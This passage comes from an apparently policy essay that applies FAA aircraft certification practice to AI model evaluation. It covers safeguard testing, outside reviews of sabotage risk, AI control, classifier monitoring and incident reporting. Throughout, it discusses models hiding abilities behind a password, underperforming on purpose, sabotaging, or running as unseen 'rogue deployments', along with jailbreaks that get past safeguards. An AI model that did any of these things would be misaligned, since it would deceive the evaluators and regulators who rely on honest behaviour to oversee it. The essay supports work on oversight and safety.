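An agreement also has to allow for surprises. The FAA does this through special conditions, and *Certified Safe* notes that the Airbus A380 had 32 of them. An AI regulator could add a requirement if a model showed an unexpected ability during training. For a test of safeguards, the parties can fix the attackers' skills, access and time, but they should let the attackers choose their attacks.

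### Testing the version that people will use

It is easier to check that two copies of a model's weights match than that two aircraft do. Aircraft of the same type always differ a little, but copies of the weights can be identical. A program can calculate a short code, called a hash, from each copy's file, and changing even one number in the weights will almost certainly change the hash.

However, a match proves less for AI, because models with identical weights can behave very differently with other tools, other instructions or a teammate who cheats, whereas two identical wings bend the same way under the same load. The rule therefore still applies, but testers have to examine the whole product, including its safeguards and the computing time that users can buy.

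Current practice often falls short of this. Most of the competition that Anthropic cited when it launched Fable 5 tested an older model, and AISI could not check the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) at least states clearly that both Anthropic's report and the review itself apply only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not to Claude Mythos Preview.

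A developer may want to use one model's results for another, as aircraft makers do for similar designs. The FAA asks applicants who claim similarity to list the differences and explain why the older system's record still applies. If a model is less capable than Opus 4.6, its developer can reasonably say that it is no better at hacking. But lower capability is weak evidence that the model is equally honest, because honesty doesn't necessarily rise or fall with ability.

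When a maker modifies an approved aircraft, the FAA expects it to at least assess how the change affects the existing safety analysis. That assessment may lead to a short statement that the analysis still holds, or to new tests. An AI developer can rerun thousands of automated tests in far less time than Boeing needed to test a wing. *Certified Safe* would require developers to rerun a large, representative sample of the tests after any fine-tuning, before approval.

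Deliberate substitution is harder to prevent. A company could get one model approved and then run another on its own computers, where outsiders can't see the model file. It could also train a model to hide its abilities unless a prompt contains a password. *Certified Safe* suggests checking records from the computing hardware and protecting employees who report violations, but still describes the problem as unsolved.

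### Who judges the evidence

In aviation, the manufacturer shows that a design complies and the FAA decides whether it does. The FAA unit responsible employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts, according to *Certified Safe*. This division of roles applies to AI without any precondition, because a company has a financial interest in a favorable result whether it sells aircraft or chatbots.

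METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest AI practice. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 carried a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. For Opus 4.6, METR received the sabotage report without the cuts Anthropic makes for the public, and reviewed a February version and a March revision. METR found the evidence in the March version generally clear but wanted more analysis in places (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

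METR was harsher about automated research, where it judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. An FAA engineer who judged the evidence for a new airliner inadequate could withhold approval. METR published its judgment in May 2026, about three months after Opus 4.6 came into use.

The company also controls much of what the reviewers can see and publish, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's November assessment showed. Reviewers who can't inspect something themselves have to assume the company answers their questions honestly.

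Even so, outsiders with enough access can make important findings. In a study described in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and private information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. Tests of public models alone could not have established this, because it depends on what happens inside the companies.

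An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires an independent audit of large AI developers every year from 2028. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026, so an annual audit may be better at checking whether a company follows its own procedures than at judging each model before release.

An outside judge needs expertise, which may be scarce in government. *Certified Safe* reports that only about 5 percent of people with doctorates in AI work there. Companies can also deceive an outside judge. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion over a fraud charge connected with the approval of the 737 MAX. To make deception harder, the proposal would have regulators repeat a sample of the developer's experiments without saying in advance which ones.

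### Writing down the assumptions

The FAA's guidance on assumptions may be the most useful aviation guidance for AI, because it is meant for situations where engineers lack knowledge. Applicants have to name and justify the assumptions behind an analysis, and they normally add margin where they can't validate a critical assumption.

Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help a beginner break into a company. This depends on at least three assumptions:

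- The testers drew out the model's full ability.
- The model did not underperform on purpose.
- Nobody will soon develop much better tools for it.

For example, if the developer can't support the second assumption, it should treat the model as more capable than its score suggests and apply stronger safeguards.

Safety cases can hide assumptions as well as expose them. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for a hacking safety case because it goes straight from test results to the claim of "no risk" of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why a model that fails the tests can't carry out such an attack. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms a decision somebody has already made.

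Anthropic's risk reports are the nearest practice in 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the 186-page report, notes that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its best tests had become too easy for its models. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with disclosing a lot of information that it did not have to, some of it alarming.

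Admitting that a test no longer works is better than hiding it, but under the FAA's rule, a developer that loses its best evidence should also assume a worse result or add protection. Keeping the same rating with less confidence does neither. OpenAI was more cautious when GPT-6 Astra's early results were too strong to rule out the highest danger level for hacking.

The FAA also lets makers relax extra precautions, such as frequent checks of a part, once experience in service supplies the missing data. AI developers can do the same for ordinary use, as Anthropic did when it narrowed its very broad block on biology questions. Developers should be slower to relax protection against attackers, since six months without an incident may only mean that nobody skilled has tried yet.

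### Assuming that one part will fail

Aircraft designers must assume that any single failure can happen, however unlikely it is. This rule doesn't need a failure rate, so it works even when the environment is unknown. It also works against an attacker, because an attack is another way for a protection to fail.

The FAA allows an exception for a failure that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree would not happen, but applicants can't use probabilities to argue for it. Nobody could claim this exception for a language model's misbehaviour, given what tests have already found. A designer should therefore assume the model will fail and ask what else would prevent the harm. AI researchers call this approach "control". Feakins and colleagues report that AISI researchers have sketched a safety case based on it. Control also answers part of Shlegeris's objection, because it treats the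 model much like an employee who might be dishonest.

A company might use an AI agent to read and pay invoices. The designer assumes that the agent will one day try to pay a false invoice, so a separate program allows payments only to suppliers on an approved list. If the agent can also add suppliers to that list, an attacker who misleads the agent defeats both its judgment and the list, and the FAA would count this as a single failure. The company could fix this by letting only a person in another department change the list.

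Companies sometimes rely on a person to approve an AI agent's actions. The FAA lets engineers rely on a pilot's response, but only after they verify that the warning will appear and that the crew will recognise it and can reasonably be expected to act in time. It considers the probability of crew error too uncertain to calculate. An AI developer that relies on human approval should likewise test whether people notice a harmful action among hundreds of harmless ones.

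A backup can also fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that the company had not noticed earlier. The gap made the company's past rating for known chemical and biological dangers look too favourable. For a hidden failure, the FAA multiplies the average failure rate by the time the failure can stay hidden, and usually requires the result to be no more than 1 in 1,000. If a classifier fails once in ten years on average, an eleven-month gap gives about 0.09, which is 90 times the limit. The company would have to check the classifier about every three and a half days to meet the limit.

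The FAA prefers automatic monitoring to periodic checks. An AI company could do this cheaply by sending its classifiers a few known harmful requests every hour and raising an alarm if one gets through. That would catch a classifier that had stopped working, but not a new jailbreak.

The rule is harder to follow when the harm comes from information. Once a user has seen a dangerous answer, nothing can take it back, so every backup has to act before then. When an agent needs many steps to cause harm, there is more time to stop it, but monitoring agents is still unreliable, as AISI's sandbox tests showed.

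### Envelopes, margins and probabilities

An envelope is useful only if the environment is known and doesn't push a design towards its weakest point, as an attacker would. A company can recreate these conditions by limiting an agent's tools, but nobody can define a useful envelope for everything people might type.

The FAA describes margins as an allowance for adverse conditions that nobody has defined or can foresee. That seems well suited to AI, provided people know what to measure and how quickly they might use up the margin. In the earlier example, a model became dangerous at a hacking horizon of 16 hours, and a test with a small token budget measured its horizon at 2 hours. If new models double the horizon every four months, a rate within the range of recent estimates, the developer seems to have a year to prepare.

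With a larger budget, however, the same model reached 14 hours. At that level, the margin would last only about three weeks. A developer can still use margins, but it needs to measure them from its strongest test and update the result often.

Probability targets depend on all three preconditions. They remain useful for frequent, limited errors, such as an agent putting reports in the wrong category, because a company can count and correct these. They fail for catastrophes because the target rates are too low to test and an attacker can change the actual rates.

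The FAA can use numbers where physics and past data support them. *Certified Safe* cites the agency's rule for space launches, which limits the expected number of casualties from debris, toxic gas and blast to 0.0001. According to the paper, AI regulators probably could not be so precise, but they may not need to be. It suggests a standard from British safety law, under which a company must reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", as long as the risk is already below a clearly unacceptable level.

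Feakins and colleagues favour the same British standard. They point out that if an accident could end humanity, even a tiny probability of one seems to produce an infinite risk. The standard avoids this problem because its test is whether reducing the risk further would cost grossly more than it is worth.

This still requires an estimate of how much a safeguard reduces the risk. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and might prevent a disaster that would cost $100 billion. If it lowers the probability of the disaster by one in 1,000, it is worth $100 million, and the company should buy it. If it lowers the probability by one in 100,000, it is worth only $1 million. For most AI safeguards, nobody can currently tell which case applies, so "reasonably practicable" may end up meaning whatever the company is willing to pay.

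Even supporters of safety cases don't expect AI to match aviation's low risk levels soon. In the debate with Shlegeris, one participant thought a safety case for very powerful AI might get the risk of disaster down to around 1 to 5 percent, and called that level horrifying. Developers can give such estimates if they present them as judgments rather than measurements. Words such as "low" avoid false precision but make it hard to tell how much the risk has changed between reports.

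### Reporting failures and withdrawing models

AI developers have longer to report failures than aircraft makers, who have 24 hours. California's law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Starting in January 2027, New York will give them 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

A report about one copy of a model is useful for all of them, because a jailbreak that works on one copy will usually work on every other copy with the same safeguards. Reports also need to be fast. Amazon's researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its launch, so an attacker could do a lot of damage in 15 days.

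Deadlines help only if somebody notices the failure. Anthropic could not have reported its classifier gap during the months it didn't know about it. What counts as reportable also matters. Aviation learns from failures that hurt nobody, and the A320 repair began after an incident that caused only minor injuries. *Certified Safe* recommends a central record of near misses as well as actual harm. Reports that could teach attackers what to do should stay confidential until the developer has fixed the problem.

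The power to withdraw a product works without any of the three preconditions. It is most valuable when they fail, because it limits the damage from evidence that turned out to be wrong. In June 2026 the US government showed it could use this power quickly, when its export controls led Anthropic to suspend its two most advanced models. Anthropic could switch off its own service, whereas in the A320 case mechanics had to visit thousands of aircraft.

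But the government had to improvise with export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology but don't specify what repair will end the restriction, as an airworthiness directive does. Anthropic considered the jailbreak that led to the controls minor, and there was no agreed standard for deciding who was right. If companies expect a small finding to shut down a whole service, they may be less willing to let outsiders look for problems. A better suspension power would set out in advance what evidence justifies a suspension, how a developer can respond to that evidence and what the developer must fix.

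Reporting and withdrawal are of little use once a model's weights are published, so a regulator that wants to keep the model out of use has to decide before then.
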